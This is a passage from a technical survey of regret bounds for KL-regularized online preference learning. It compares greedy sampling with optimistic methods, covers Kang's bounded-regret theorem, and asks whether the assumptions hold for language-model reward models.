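4. Both π̂ and π̃ are best replies to π̂, one under the estimated preferences and the other under the true ones. If the estimate is accurate, they must be close.
5. The likelihood ratio converts all these errors into errors on sampled pairs, and the eluder dimension bounds their sum.

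Step 4 multiplies the prediction error by up to 2η·e^(4η), and squaring this produces a factor of e^(8η). The theorem as stated has only e^η, but Wang and colleagues point out that the proof in the appendix gives ηe^(3η) + η³e^(9η). At η = 1, with the proof's constants, the multiplier of d·log(NT/δ) is about 130,000. For the Bradley–Terry model, the appendix gives 4η·e^(2η+1), which is about 80 at η = 1.

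### Replacing the eluder dimension with log T

The eluder dimension accounts for a learner that keeps moving to responses its data give no information about. A greedy learner under a KL penalty cannot do that, because no response is more than e^(2η) times as likely under its next policy as under any earlier one. Wang and colleagues use this to remove the eluder dimension from the bound. Their proof is simplest for direct ratings.

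1. The loss in round t is at most η·S_t, where S_t is the mean squared error of the current estimate under some Gibbs policy between the learner's policy and the best one.
2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared errors of the current estimate under all t − 1 earlier policies add up to at most 72·log(2NT³/δ), in every round.
3. The policy in step 1 gives no response more than e^(2η) times the probability it had under any earlier policy. S_t is therefore at most e^(2η) times the error under each of those policies, and so at most e^(2η) times their average. This gives S_t ≤ 72·e^(2η)·log(2NT³/δ)/(t − 1).
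4. The sum of 1/(t − 1) from t = 2 to T is at most 1 + log T.

The regret is therefore at most

η + 72·η·e^(2η)·(1 + log T)·log(2NT³/δ).

In the example with 1,024 candidate rewards, each favoring a different response, the eluder dimension is at least 1,023. The factor that replaces it, e^(2η)·log T, is only 85 at η = 1 and T = 100,000. Greedy sampling finds the one good response no faster than other methods. But if π0 is uniform, a learner that always uses π0 loses only 0.0007 per round.

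The same argument, applied to the comparison algorithm of Wu and colleagues, gives a regret of order ηe^(2η)·log T·log(NT/δ) under the Bradley–Terry model. Wang and colleagues also repair a step in the eluder-dimension version of the proof. As in the analysis of Ji and colleagues, this step has to connect expected uncertainties with those of the pairs actually drawn. The repair adds only a log(1/δ) term to d.

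The proof does not require the learner to collect data with its current policy. It works for any sequence of Gibbs policies, including π0 in every round. Using π0 would give a smaller factor, since its ratio to the other policies is at most e^η. Wu and colleagues' offline theorem for the Bradley–Terry model is consistent with this, showing that about ηe^(2η)·log(N/δ)/ε comparisons are enough if both responses in every comparison come from π0. These results therefore do not show that online data is better than offline data, unlike the analysis by Kim and colleagues, in which better policies improve the coverage of later batches.

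The responses from π0 also allow a smaller factor in the online Bradley–Terry bound. Let Δ be the error in the estimated reward. If one response comes from π0, the mean squared error in the reward difference is at least the variance of Δ under π0. The loss is at most (η/2)·e^η times that variance, so e^η can replace e^(2η).

### When does the bound become informative?

With η = 1, a million candidate rewards, δ = 0.01 and 100,000 rounds of direct ratings, the bound is about 357,000, more than three times the number of rounds. It is the product of 72·e² (532), 1 + log T (12.5) and the last logarithm (53.7).

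The bound is even weaker than this comparison suggests. An inequality in the appendix of Wang and colleagues limits the loss in any round to η/2, so at η = 1 the regret over 100,000 rounds cannot exceed 50,000, whatever the learner does. The bound falls below T after about 430,000 rounds and below T/2 after about 950,000. It guarantees an average loss of at most 0.01 only after about 75 million rounds.

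Better constants would tighten the bound at η = 1. The concentration argument that Wang and colleagues use for general preferences would reduce the constant 72 to 18 if applied to ratings, and the exact formula for the loss saves another factor of two. The bound at 100,000 rounds would then be about 45,000, just below the maximum possible regret. For larger η, the exponential factor outweighs these savings. With the original constants, the bound averages less than 1 per round after 9 million rounds at η = 2, but this takes 1.6 quadrillion rounds at η = 10.

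### A sharper bound on the Nash gap

For general preferences, Wang and colleagues avoid the factor of e^(9η) by treating the opponent more directly. They start from the exact identity that the Nash gap of π̂ equals (1/η)·KL(π̂‖π̃), where π̃ is again the strongest opponent in the true game. In the earlier example with three groups of raters, the learner's KL divergence from the strongest opponent at η = 2 is 0.154, and dividing by η gives the gap of 0.077 found there.

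The gap is also at most the product of two quantities, the distance between π̂ and π̃ and the error in the estimated preferences. But by the identity, these two policies can be far apart only if the gap is large. If distance is measured by the sum of (π̂ − π̃)²/π0, it is at most 2ηe^η times the gap. Therefore

gap ≤ √(2ηe^η · gap) · (root-mean-square error),

and dividing by √gap and squaring gives a gap of at most 2ηe^η times the mean squared error. The error here is for pairs with one response from π̂ and one from π0, which are the pairs that the judge compares.

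The table lists the resulting factors, without constants. Its last row is for an algorithm by Wang and colleagues that explores deliberately. It keeps the main policy greedy but chooses the second response to make the comparison as uncertain as possible, much as the enhancer does in the first analyses.

| Analysis for general preferences | Factor in η | η = 1 | η = 3 | Multiplied by log(NT/δ) and |
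|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, Wu and colleagues | ηe^(3η) + η³e^(9η) | 8,100 | 14 trillion | d |
| Greedy, Wang and colleagues | ηe^η | 2.7 | 60 | d + log(1/δ) |
| Greedy, Wang and colleagues, no eluder dimension | ηe^(3η) | 20 | 24,000 | log T |
| Uncertain second response, Wang and colleagues | η | 1 | 3 | d + log(1/δ) |

The algorithm in the last row also has a square-root bound that doesn't depend on η, so its guarantee holds even when the penalty is very weak. But the algorithm has to search all possible responses for the most uncertain one, which is impossible for text.

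### Is the exponential factor real?

Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy sampling needs exponential factors in η. A variant of the earlier example with a stock answer and an unfamiliar one suggests that it does. Suppose π0 now gives the unfamiliar answer with probability e^(−η/2). The stock answer has a reward of 0, and the two candidate reward functions assign the unfamiliar answer 0 and 1.

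Until the judge sees the unfamiliar answer, a learner may settle on the first candidate, whose policy is π0. If the second candidate is true, the learner loses about 0.5 per round until the unfamiliar answer turns up by chance. This takes ½·e^(η/2) rounds on average, or about 74 at η = 10 and 11,000 at η = 20. An optimistic learner would give the unfamiliar answer almost every time from the start.

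If the answer is even rarer, with probability e^(1−η), the learner loses less per round but waits longer, and its total loss is of order e^η/η. The factor e^η in the improved Bradley–Terry bound therefore cannot be made much smaller for a greedy learner that breaks ties in this unlucky way. Breaking ties in favour of the more promising candidate, which is already a form of optimism, would solve the problem here.

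### Greedy sampling and optimism in simulations

Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with the optimistic algorithm KL-UCB on a small problem with direct ratings, three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They ran each algorithm for 5,000 rounds at ten values of η from 0.5 to 2,000 and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Greedy sampling had much lower regret for small and moderate η. As η grew, greedy sampling sometimes kept choosing poor responses, and KL-UCB eventually did better.

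Two responses that are equally likely under π0 and whose estimated rewards differ by 0.1 show why. At η = 0.5, the greedy policy gives the lower-rated response 49% of the time, so it keeps collecting data on both, and a bonus would mostly distort a policy that already explores. At η = 100, it gives the lower-rated response 0.005% of the time and would probably never try that response in 5,000 rounds, even if the estimate were wrong.

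Wang and colleagues conclude that the simulation closely matches their theory. The direction matches, since the greedy bound is smaller only when e^(2η)·log T is below the eluder dimension. However, the bounds are far too loose to predict the results. Even at η = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the greedy bound is about 30,000, but regret over 5,000 rounds cannot exceed 1,250.

Wu and colleagues ran simulations with comparison feedback, six responses, five features and η = 1. Greedy sampling and optimism had similar regret, but greedy sampling's was slightly higher in the long run. Wang and colleagues found the reverse for small η. The size of the bonus may explain the difference. In their Bradley–Terry experiment, Wu and colleagues multiplied the uncertainty by 0.3 or 0.5, whereas the theoretical bonus for KL-UCB would multiply it by about 16 in a problem of the size Wang and colleagues used. For general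 preferences, Wu and colleagues replaced the bonus with a tournament among responses from the current policy, so that experiment hardly tests optimism. Greedy sampling also converged at η = 2 and η = 3, the largest values Wu and colleagues tried.

### Other penalties and bilinear preferences

The likelihood-ratio argument depends on the formula for the Gibbs policy, which is specific to the KL penalty. Lee and colleagues (ICML 2026) prove fast rates for greedy sampling with any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as a quadratic. The KL and chi-squared divergences both qualify.

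In exchange, they assume a more specific form of preferences. Each response has a known vector φ of k features, and

P(a beats b) = σ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)),

where Θ is an unknown k × k matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. This condition makes the two win probabilities for each pair add up to 1. The model includes Bradley–Terry preferences with linear rewards, if one of the features is a constant, but it also allows cycles. With two features, let A, B and C be unit vectors at 120° to one another, and let the off-diagonal entries of Θ be 0.8 and −0.8. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, as in the example with three groups of raters.

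The proof again bounds the Nash gap by a quantity that contains the gap itself. If the learner plays against its own policy, errors in Θ cancel on average, because swapping the two responses reverses their sign. So, to first order, the gap is at most the error in Θ times the distance between π̂ and its strongest opponent, π̃. Strong convexity limits the squared distance to a multiple of η times the gap, so the gap is at most about η times the squared error. The distance is the sum of |π̂ − π̃|, without the 1/π0 weights that Wang and colleagues use, so the bound has no factor of e^η.

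For logistic preferences, the regret of greedy sampling is then of order

η · k⁴ · (log T)² / C_min,

up to a factor for the flatness of σ. The same algorithm also satisfies a bound of order k²·√(T/C_min), up to logarithms, which takes over when η is large.

The constant C_min comes from an assumption about feature diversity. A fixed exploration policy generates the second response in each comparison, and under this policy the squared component of φ in every direction must average at least C_min. The learner therefore still relies on deliberate exploration, even though its main policy is greedy. As with the coverage constant D², a feature that appears in only one in a million responses makes 1/C_min at least a million.

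Lee and colleagues require feature vectors of length at most 1, so the average squared components in k perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. C_min is therefore at most 1/k, and the logarithmic bound grows at least as fast as k⁵. This holds even for well-conditioned sets of responses, such as hypercubes, for which they describe 1/C_min as a harmless constant.

One method for problems with many features but a matrix Θ of low rank 2r explores first and then commits to one policy. After T₀ rounds of exploration, the squared error is of order 1/T₀, so the remaining rounds add about ηT/T₀ to the regret in total. Setting T₀ to about √(ηT) balances this against the regret from exploration and gives a total regret of order √(ηrT)/C_min². If the loss were proportional to the error instead of its square, the same method would give regret of order T^(2/3). The bound has no explicit factor of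 k, but 1/C_min² is at least k².

The diversity assumption is unnecessary for some penalties if the second response comes from π0. For the KL penalty, e^η then replaces 1/C_min. The result agrees with the ηe^η·d·log(NT/δ) of Wang and colleagues, because d and the logarithm of the covering number are both of order k²·log T for a k × k matrix, which has about k² parameters. Their version without the eluder dimension would remove a factor of k² here but replace e^η with e^(3η).

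For the chi-squared penalty, η replaces 1/C_min. The best policy under that penalty raises a response's probability by a factor that grows only linearly with η, so π0's responses remain informative about the learner's policy even when the penalty is weak. At η = 10, the factor falls from 22,000 to 10. As with the mixed penalty, however, each bound is on regret against the best policy for its own objective.

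## When can total regret stay bounded however long training runs?

The best bounds so far let regret grow like log T. If a learner instead made only a limited number of mistakes, its total regret might stay below a constant for every T, written O(1). Kang (2026) proves an O(1) bound for greedy training in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, a revised version of the paper on greedy alignment cited earlier. However, the proof uses a different measure of regret and a strong assumption about the rewards.

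### Scoring only the top response

For each prompt, let a_R(x) be the response with the highest reward under R, among those that π0 can produce. If R̂ is the fitted reward and R* the true one, the temperature-zero regret of a round is the average over prompts of

R*(x, a_{R*}(x)) − R*(x, a_{R̂}(x)).

The learner still samples from its Gibbs policy during training, but its temperature-zero regret depends only on which response the fitted reward ranks first. In the earlier example with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, a learner that estimates A's reward as 0.75 has a KL-regularized gap of 0.015 at η = 2. Its temperature-zero regret is zero because it ranks A first.

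Kang compares this measure to simple regret (the subject of *Simple Regret Minimization for Contextual Bandits*, 2018), which scores the option a learner would recommend rather than the ones it tries along the way. This measure's name refers to the limit of the Gibbs policy as η goes to infinity, not to the common practice of running a language model at a sampling temperature of zero, which picks the most likely token at each step. In the same example at η = 0.5, the most likely response is C, the worst one, because π0 favours it.

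Once the learner has found the best response, the remaining regret comes from error in its estimate of how much better that response is. Kang concludes that, after finitely many rounds, the logarithmic regret in the bound of Wu and colleagues comes entirely from the randomness of the KL-regularized policy. This is not quite right, because the benchmark π* is random too, so a learner that knows the true rewards has a KL-regularized gap of zero, however much its policy randomizes. The gap of 0.015 arises because the learner underestimates A's lead and gives A a probability of 0.41 instead of 0.53.

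### The two conditions

Kang assumes Bradley–Terry preferences (or their extension to choices among more than two responses) and a reward class that contains the true reward. Subtracting a constant for each prompt gives every reward an average of zero under π0. The theorem also requires two conditions.

- **Compactness.** The class is compact in the supremum norm over the responses that π0 can produce, and each reward is continuous in the response. Text is discrete, so continuity holds automatically for language models.
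- **A uniform gap.** There is a single number Δ > 0 such that, for every reward in the class and almost every prompt, one response beats all the others by at least Δ.

The gap condition applies to all the candidates, including those that turn out to be false.

### The proof

With two responses per round, both from the current policy, the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose two rewards in the class differ by less than Δ/2 everywhere. Under one of them, the best response leads by at least Δ. Switching to the other reward shrinks that lead by less than Δ, so the same response stays on top.
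2. Compactness provides a finite net of width Δ/8. Every reward has the same best responses as its nearest neighbour in the net, so the whole class contains only finitely many best-response rules.
3. Any two different rules disagree on some fraction of prompts. If q is the smallest such fraction, a reward with the wrong rule has a regret of at least qΔ. With Δ = 0.1 and q = 1%, for example, regret is either exactly zero or at least 0.001.
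4. Now consider comparisons between two responses from π0. A candidate with the same expected log-loss as the truth must predict the same win probabilities, so it equals the true reward and has no regret. Every candidate with positive regret therefore has a higher expected loss than the truth. Because the class is compact, these excess losses have a smallest value, γ₀, which is above zero.
5. The learner samples from Gibbs policies, not from π0. If all rewards lie between −B and B, a Gibbs policy gives each response at least e^(−2ηB) times its probability under π0. The excess loss is then at least γ = e^(−4ηB)·γ₀ in every round.
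6. The fitted reward can have the wrong rule after t rounds only if luck has hidden this excess. A net of width γ/32 and a concentration inequality limit the probability of that to 2N·e^(−ct), where N is the size of the net and c = γ²/(128·(log 2 + 2B)²).
7. These probabilities shrink exponentially, so their sum over all rounds is finite.

If D is the largest possible loss in a round, the expected total regret is at most

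D · (1 + ⌈log(2N)/c⌉ + 1/(e^c − 1)), for every T,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. There is no eluder dimension and no separate coverage assumption. As in the analysis of greedy sampling by Wu and colleagues, the KL penalty keeps the learner trying everything that π0 tries.

The result also holds for online DPO if the policy class consists of the Gibbs policies of the rewards, because the two losses are then equal on any dataset.

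In ordinary bandit problems, a gap typically gives regret of order log T rather than a constant, because the learner has to keep testing inferior options and each test adds regret. Earlier work reached a constant in settings where testing adds no regret or is unnecessary. *Adaptive Exploration in Linear Contextual Bandit* (2019) shows that optimistic algorithms have bounded regret if the features of the best options for the various contexts span the whole feature space, because choosing the best option in each context then teaches the learner about all the others. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) uses a known gap. Its learner adds an observation to its data only when its uncertainty is large, which happens a limited number of times, and the remaining rounds cause no regret. The closest precedent for step 3 is a proposition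 in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018), which directly assumes that every other policy is worse than the best by a fixed margin and also limits how widely near-optimal policies can disagree.

All three count the loss from the options the learner picks. In Kang's theorem, the Gibbs policy never stops sampling inferior responses, but the regret measure leaves out the reward lost by sampling them. That lost reward still grows in proportion to T when η is fixed, as it does with any fixed penalty.

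### How large is the constant?

With B = 1, η = 1 and a loss gap of γ₀ = 0.05, the factor e^(−4ηB) is 1/54.6, so γ is about 0.00092 and 1/c is about 1.1 billion rounds. With a million candidate rewards, the bound on total regret is about 17 billion times D. A learner that incurred the maximum regret in every round would satisfy this bound for about the first 17 billion rounds, so the bound is uninformative until training has run longer than that.

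Kang also proves an offline version, in which both responses in every comparison come from π0. After n comparisons, the expected regret is at most 2DN·e^(−cn), with γ₀ in place of γ in the formulas for c and the net, so the number of comparisons needed to bring the regret below ε grows only like log(1/ε). Since γ₀ is larger than γ, the offline guarantee is much better than the online one.

| Source of the two responses | η | 1/c |
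|---|---|---|
| Both from π0 (offline) | Any | 371,000 |
| One from the current policy, one from π0 | 1 | 20 million |
| Both from the current policy | 1 | 1.1 billion |
| Both from the current policy | 2 | 3.3 trillion |

The middle case isn't in the paper, but the same proof covers it with one factor of e^(−2ηB) instead of two. So the theorem gives no reason to prefer online data. Its proof treats the Gibbs policy only as a worse version of π0 and doesn't use the fact that the learner samples good responses more often as it improves.

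If a learner has one prompt and two responses that are equally likely under π0, and only has to find out which response is better by 0.45, the loss gap is 0.05. At η = 1, maximum likelihood then ranks the wrong response first in only about 20 rounds on average. The loss gap is smaller with many prompts. If the best responses to M equally likely prompts can vary independently, a candidate may be wrong on just one prompt, so γ₀ shrinks like 1/M and 1/c grows like M².

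Much of the constant comes from squaring γ in step 6. The concentration inequality used there requires only that the losses be bounded. For finite classes, the likelihood-ratio argument gives an exponent proportional to γ rather than γ². Kang uses that argument in an appendix on general preferences. For a finite class of Bradley–Terry rewards, with the same B, η and γ₀, it would replace 1.1 billion with at most about 8,700. The bound for a million candidates would fall from 17 billion times D to about 130,000 times D.

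### Does compactness cover the earlier assumptions?

Kang states that the compactness condition subsumes the finite classes and bounded covering numbers that Xiong et al., Ye et al., and Wu et al. assume. This is correct for finite classes of bounded rewards on text, because any finite set is compact. The condition concerns rewards, so it doesn't cover finite classes of preference functions, which Kang handles in a separate theorem.

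The claim is nearly correct for bounded covering numbers. The rewards θ·φ(x,a) with θ strictly between 0 and 1 have small covering numbers, but the class isn't compact because it lacks its limits at θ = 0 and θ = 1. Such missing limits matter little, because adding them to a class hardly changes its covering numbers and, as one of Kang's lemmas implies, preserves any uniform gap.

Compactness is less restrictive in one respect, because Kang's bound needs only a finite covering number at the fixed width γ/32, whereas the logarithmic bounds need a net of width 1/T. This helps with large classes such as the earlier one of reward functions with slope at most 1. At the width of about 0.00003 in the numerical example, log N for that class is of order 35,000, which is large but doesn't grow with T.

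The theorem is still not more general than the earlier ones, because it also requires the gap. Wu and colleagues prove logarithmic KL-regularized regret for finite classes without a gap, including classes where two responses tie. Xiong and colleagues' main example, linear rewards with θ in a ball, is compact but violates the gap condition because it contains θ = 0, which gives every response the same reward.

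### What the gap condition adds

By step 1, the rewards that share a best-response rule form a set that is separated from the sets for all other rules. Any continuous path between two of these sets passes through rewards with a gap below Δ, which the class excludes. So if the class is connected, meaning it doesn't split into separate pieces, it contains only one best-response rule. Regret is then bounded because the learner can find the best response to every prompt before seeing any comparisons, by maximizing any reward in the class.

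Kang proves that linear rewards and neural networks satisfy the compactness condition if their parameters range over a compact set and the rewards depend continuously on the parameters. That set is usually a ball or a box, which is connected, so the resulting reward class is connected too. Each such class either violates the gap condition or has a single best-response rule.

Two responses, A and B, with θ the lead of A over B, make the problem concrete.

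| Allowed values of θ | Uniform gap | Best-response rules |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | None | A, B, or a tie |
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 | A only |
| −1 to −0.1, and 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 | A or B |

Only the last class satisfies the condition and leaves something to learn. To construct that class, a developer would have to know in advance that the two responses are not close in quality, and exclude the middle of the range.

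The condition is stronger than necessary for bounding regret under one particular true reward. Suppose the true reward has a gap Δ, but other rewards in the class may have ties. Any fitted reward within Δ/2 of the true reward still ranks the right response first. The rewards at least Δ/2 away form a compact set, so their excess loss has a positive minimum (ignoring differences on prompts that never occur), and steps 5 to 7 still hold. Total regret is therefore also bounded for the ball of linear rewards, provided the true reward has a gap.

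Without a uniform gap, no single constant bounds total regret for every possible truth. If the judge compares A with B in every round and θ is small, the learner ranks the wrong one first in about 2/θ² rounds and loses θ each time, for a total of about 2/θ. That is 20 for θ = 0.1 and 2,000 for θ = 0.001. For any given T, a θ of about 1/√T makes the regret of order √T, because the learner cannot tell the two responses apart within T rounds. The uniform gap assumption excludes such cases. Lee and colleagues similarly note that their √T bounds for regret without a penalty reflect the worst case, and they leave guarantees for particular instances open.

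### General preferences

A finite class needs no gap condition, because finitely many candidates give only finitely many best-response rules, a smallest positive regret and a smallest excess loss. Kang proves a theorem of this kind for general preferences, with finitely many responses and a class of M preference functions. In place of a reward, each response gets a score equal to its probability of beating the equilibrium policy, and the learner recommends the response with the highest score. The probability of a wrong recommendation after t rounds is at most (M − 1)·e^(−κt), where κ is e^(−2η) times the smallest average squared Hellinger distance, on pairs from π0, between a true preference function and a candidate that would cause regret. The argument allows win probabilities of 0 and 1.

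Kang sums these probabilities to bound total regret by 1 + (M − 1)/(e^κ − 1), which grows linearly with M. Capping each probability at 1 before summing gives a bound of about (1 + log M)/κ. For a million candidates, the second bound is more than 60,000 times smaller.

The score is a questionable target when preferences are cyclic. In the example with three groups of raters and a uniform π0, the equilibrium policy is uniform and each answer beats it half the time. All three have the same score, so a learner that always recommends A has zero regret by this measure. Yet two thirds of the raters prefer C to A, and without a KL penalty the Nash gap of always answering A is 1/6.

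### The simulation

Kang tested the theorem by running greedy training on the Bradley–Terry testbed of Wu and colleagues. Each prompt x and each of six responses a is a vector of five numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward is xᵀWa for an unknown 5 × 5 matrix W. The current policy generates one response and the uniform reference policy generates the other. Each run lasts 200 rounds, and Kang averages the results over 50 runs for each value of η.

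| η | Regret in the final round | Total regret after 200 rounds | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00012 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.00006 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.00030 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Regret per round fell almost to zero well before round 100, and total regret then levelled off. A learner that recommended responses at random would incur regret of at least 1.6 per round, so these totals are no more than it would accumulate in five rounds.

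Kang chose the problem for its gap, the difference in reward between the best and second-best responses. A script generated problems until it found one where the gap was at least 0.2 on all 20,000 random prompts. The 47th problem passed, with a minimum gap of 0.27 and an average of 1.9. The search probably made the task easier in another way, because one response is almost certainly the best for practically every prompt in the chosen problem. Reward differences are continuous in x, so if a different response were best on a sizable part of the prompt space, some of the 20,000 prompts would lie near a tie. Regret also levelled off in a second problem, where the minimum gap was 0.02.

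The theorem doesn't apply to either run, because the class of rewards the learner can fit violates the gap condition. The learner fits a matrix with entries between 0 and 1, and the zero matrix, which is allowed, makes all six responses tie. The true reward has no uniform gap either, because all rewards approach zero as the prompt vector x does, although random prompts rarely come close enough to zero for this to show. This second failure probably does no harm here, since shortening a prompt vector shrinks all the reward differences in proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged. The version of the argument that needs a gap only for the true reward therefore comes closer to explaining the result than the theorem does. Neither implies that the curves should level off after 100 rounds.

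## Do the assumptions hold for language models?

The simulations described so far involve at most a few dozen responses and unknown parameters. The learner usually fits a reward function from a class known to contain the true one. A language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses, its reward model can have billions of weights, and nobody knows which class contains the judge's preferences.

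### How large is the class?

A reward model with 8 billion trained 16-bit weights has a log N of up to 89 billion, at the earlier rate of 11.1 per weight. The finite-class proof then bounds the total squared error in predicted win probabilities by 177 billion. Always predicting 50% gives a squared error of at most 0.25 per comparison, so the bound is uninformative until there are about 710 billion comparisons. Meta's initial and online data for Llama 2 totaled 2.9 million comparisons.

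Only the weights that training changes count towards log N, because the others are fixed before the judge labels anything. The table shows how many comparisons guarantee a typical error of 0.1 in the predicted probabilities, if the class contains the truth.

| What training changes | Trained weights | Largest log N | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of an 8-billion-parameter model | 8 billion | 89 billion | 18 trillion |
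| All of a 0.4-billion-parameter model | 400 million | 4.4 billion | 890 billion |
| A small adapter in a frozen model | 10 million | 111 million | 22 billion |
| A linear head on 4,096 frozen features | 4,096 | 45,000 | 9.1 million |

The last row matches the reward model of Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, who took its 4,096 features from the last layer of Llama 3 8B. They reached 70.4% accuracy with the 6,400 actively chosen comparisons mentioned earlier, and 69.0% with 6,400 random ones. Fewer than two comparisons per weight were thus enough to rank most pairs correctly, although the guarantee requires about 1,400 times as many. (Accuracy only measures which response the model ranks higher, so the predicted probabilities could still be some way off.)

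The effective number of features may be smaller still. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) breaks human preferences into directions in the final linear layer. If 100 directions were enough, the guarantee would require only about 220,000 comparisons. But the true reward can lie outside the smaller class even when a few directions account for most of the variation in a dataset.

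A different proof could also replace log N with a smaller term without removing any weights. The union bound splits the failure probability δ equally among the N candidates. It could instead give larger shares to rewards close to the pretrained model, as long as the shares are fixed before the data arrive. If the fitted reward gets a fraction w of δ, log(1/w) replaces log N in the bound on its error. This would help if the changes training makes to the pretrained model can be described in few bits, but none of the regret analyses measures how many bits they take.

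Even the linear head has a large eluder dimension. At 2.9 million comparisons, the elliptical potential lemma bounds it by about 65,000. The logarithmic regret bounds multiply this by log N, here 45,000, which gives about 3 billion, a thousand times the number of comparisons. Freezing the features is therefore not enough to make these bounds informative at realistic scales.

### Is the truth in the class?

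Preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry model even without cycles. Suppose half the raters assign rewards of 6, 3 and 0 to responses A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent. A randomly chosen rater prefers A to B with probability 72.6%, and B to C with the same probability. A Bradley–Terry model that matches these two figures predicts that A beats C 87.6% of the time, but the true figure is 74.9%. If the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best-fitting reward gives preference probabilities that are off by 5.6 percentage points on every pair, however much data the learner collects.

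The estimate also depends on which pairs the judge compares. Comparing A with C gives A an estimated lead of 1.09, while comparing each of them with B gives 1.95. In an online loop the policy determines the comparisons, so the fitted reward can change just because the policy has changed.

Ye and colleagues cite studies of decision-making in which human preferences sometimes form cycles. The preferences of language models, which often stand in for human judges, can also form cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains these cycles as a mixture of several consistent orderings, as in the example with three groups of raters. Cycles may become less common as models improve. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle on questions from Quora.

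*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a general preference model designed to represent cycles. Such models require only that the two win probabilities for a pair add up to 1, but even this fails if the judge favours whichever response comes first. Six of the 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences* had a position bias strong enough for one position to win at least about 76% of the time. Showing the responses in random order makes the probabilities add up to 1 again, because each is then an average over both orders.

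Reward-model accuracy is weaker evidence about realizability. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports 83% accuracy for a model that combines text embeddings with features such as response length and toxicity. This is higher than the 70% mentioned earlier, but the data are different, and disagreement among raters could again explain the remaining errors.

More specific tests suggest that fitted reward models miss part of what judges care about. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) found that reward models often did poorly at capturing several of six preference dimensions at once. In *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), reward models trained on only the first 40% or 50% of each response scored about as well overall as models trained on full responses. On one dataset, cutting the training responses in half raised the reasoning score from 60% to 84%. A class that can ignore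 the second half of a response can represent what the model trained on half responses learned, so the full-response model's lower score is probably due to the data or the training rather than too small a class.

### What does a wrong class cost?

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study what happens when the class does not contain the true reward. They let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best reward function in the class. Their algorithm for direct ratings resembles KL-UCB but adds ζ to the uncertainty bonus, so that the estimate stays optimistic even though the class is wrong. The theorem gives a regret of order

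η · [d · log(NT/δ) + T·ζ²].

The first term is the earlier logarithmic bound, and the second grows linearly in T. Some linear regret is unavoidable if the learner can only use Gibbs policies from its class, because even the best of these policies may differ from π*. By the quadratic argument, the Gibbs policy of the class's best reward function loses at most ηζ²/2 per round, or 0.005 at η = 1 and ζ = 0.1.

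However, the theorem understates the regret the learner can incur while exploring. The average rating can differ from the best function in the class by ζ in each of the T rounds, so the in-sample error can reach about Tζ². The eluder dimension d should multiply this error as it multiplies log N, but the second term of the stated bound has no factor of d.

An example shows that the factor can't simply be dropped. Take k features and k³ responses whose feature vectors are nearly perpendicular, and let one response have a reward 1/2 higher than all the others. A linear reward that favours this response has an error of at most about 1/√k on every response, up to logarithms. Rating the other responses doesn't help identify the best one, so finding it takes about k³/2 tries. If π0 is uniform and η = 12·log k, the learner loses about 1/4 per round until it finds that response. For large k, the stated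 bound allows a loss of only about 1/k per round, up to logarithms.

With the missing factor restored, the bound is of order η·d·[log(NT/δ) + T·ζ²]. For d = 100 and η = 1, the second term adds 0.01 per round at ζ = 0.01, but 1 per round at ζ = 0.1, which makes the bound useless. For the linear head, whose eluder dimension is 65,000, ζ would have to be below 0.0004 to keep this term under 0.01 per round.

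It is hard to check whether ζ is that small, because a single badly misjudged response makes it large, even if no policy would give that response. Hong and colleagues assume that the learner is given ζ, but suggest trying a range of values if ζ is unknown. They leave to future work both preference feedback and measuring errors only on responses the policy produces.

The second of these matters in practice. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained linear heads on frozen features to judge image captions and found that higher accuracy on preference pairs need not lead to better choices among a policy's own samples. Retraining on verified samples from the policy improved these choices but lowered benchmark accuracy. A reward model can therefore have low average error on a fixed dataset and still misjudge the policy's own samples.

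### How far does training move the policy?

For rewards with range B, the bound on a Gibbs policy's ratio to π0 changes from e^η to e^(ηB), so the KL divergence between them is at most ηB. If training produces something close to a Gibbs policy, a measured divergence is therefore a lower bound on ηB. Ye and colleagues cite ratios above e^25 from early RLHF training, which imply that ηB was above 25. The factor e^(2η) in the greedy bounds becomes e^(2ηB), which would then exceed 5 · 10²¹. The improved factor e^η becomes e^(ηB), which would still exceed e^25.

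Ye and colleagues also measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two instruction-tuned Gemma models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters. This shows how poorly one model's responses can cover another's, which matters when developers use a large model's responses to train a smaller one. Neither Gemma model was trained from the other, so the figure does not measure how far training moves a model.

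More recently, *Shallow Preference Signals* compared a Llama 3 8B model after iterative DPO with its supervised starting point on 1,000 instructions. The divergence was high for the first tokens and much smaller for later ones. But small divergences can add up, because the divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token (a lemma in *Sparse but Critical*, 2026). An average of 0.05 per token over 300 tokens gives 15, and e^(2 · 15) is about 10 trillion.

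Measured divergences also have sampling error. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note that the exact value is intractable and that the usual estimate, an average of log(π/π0) over sampled responses, has high variance and can even be negative. They reduce the variance by computing the divergence exactly over the possible next tokens at each position of a sampled response. But the greedy proofs depend on the largest ratio between two policies, which can occur on a response that was never sampled.

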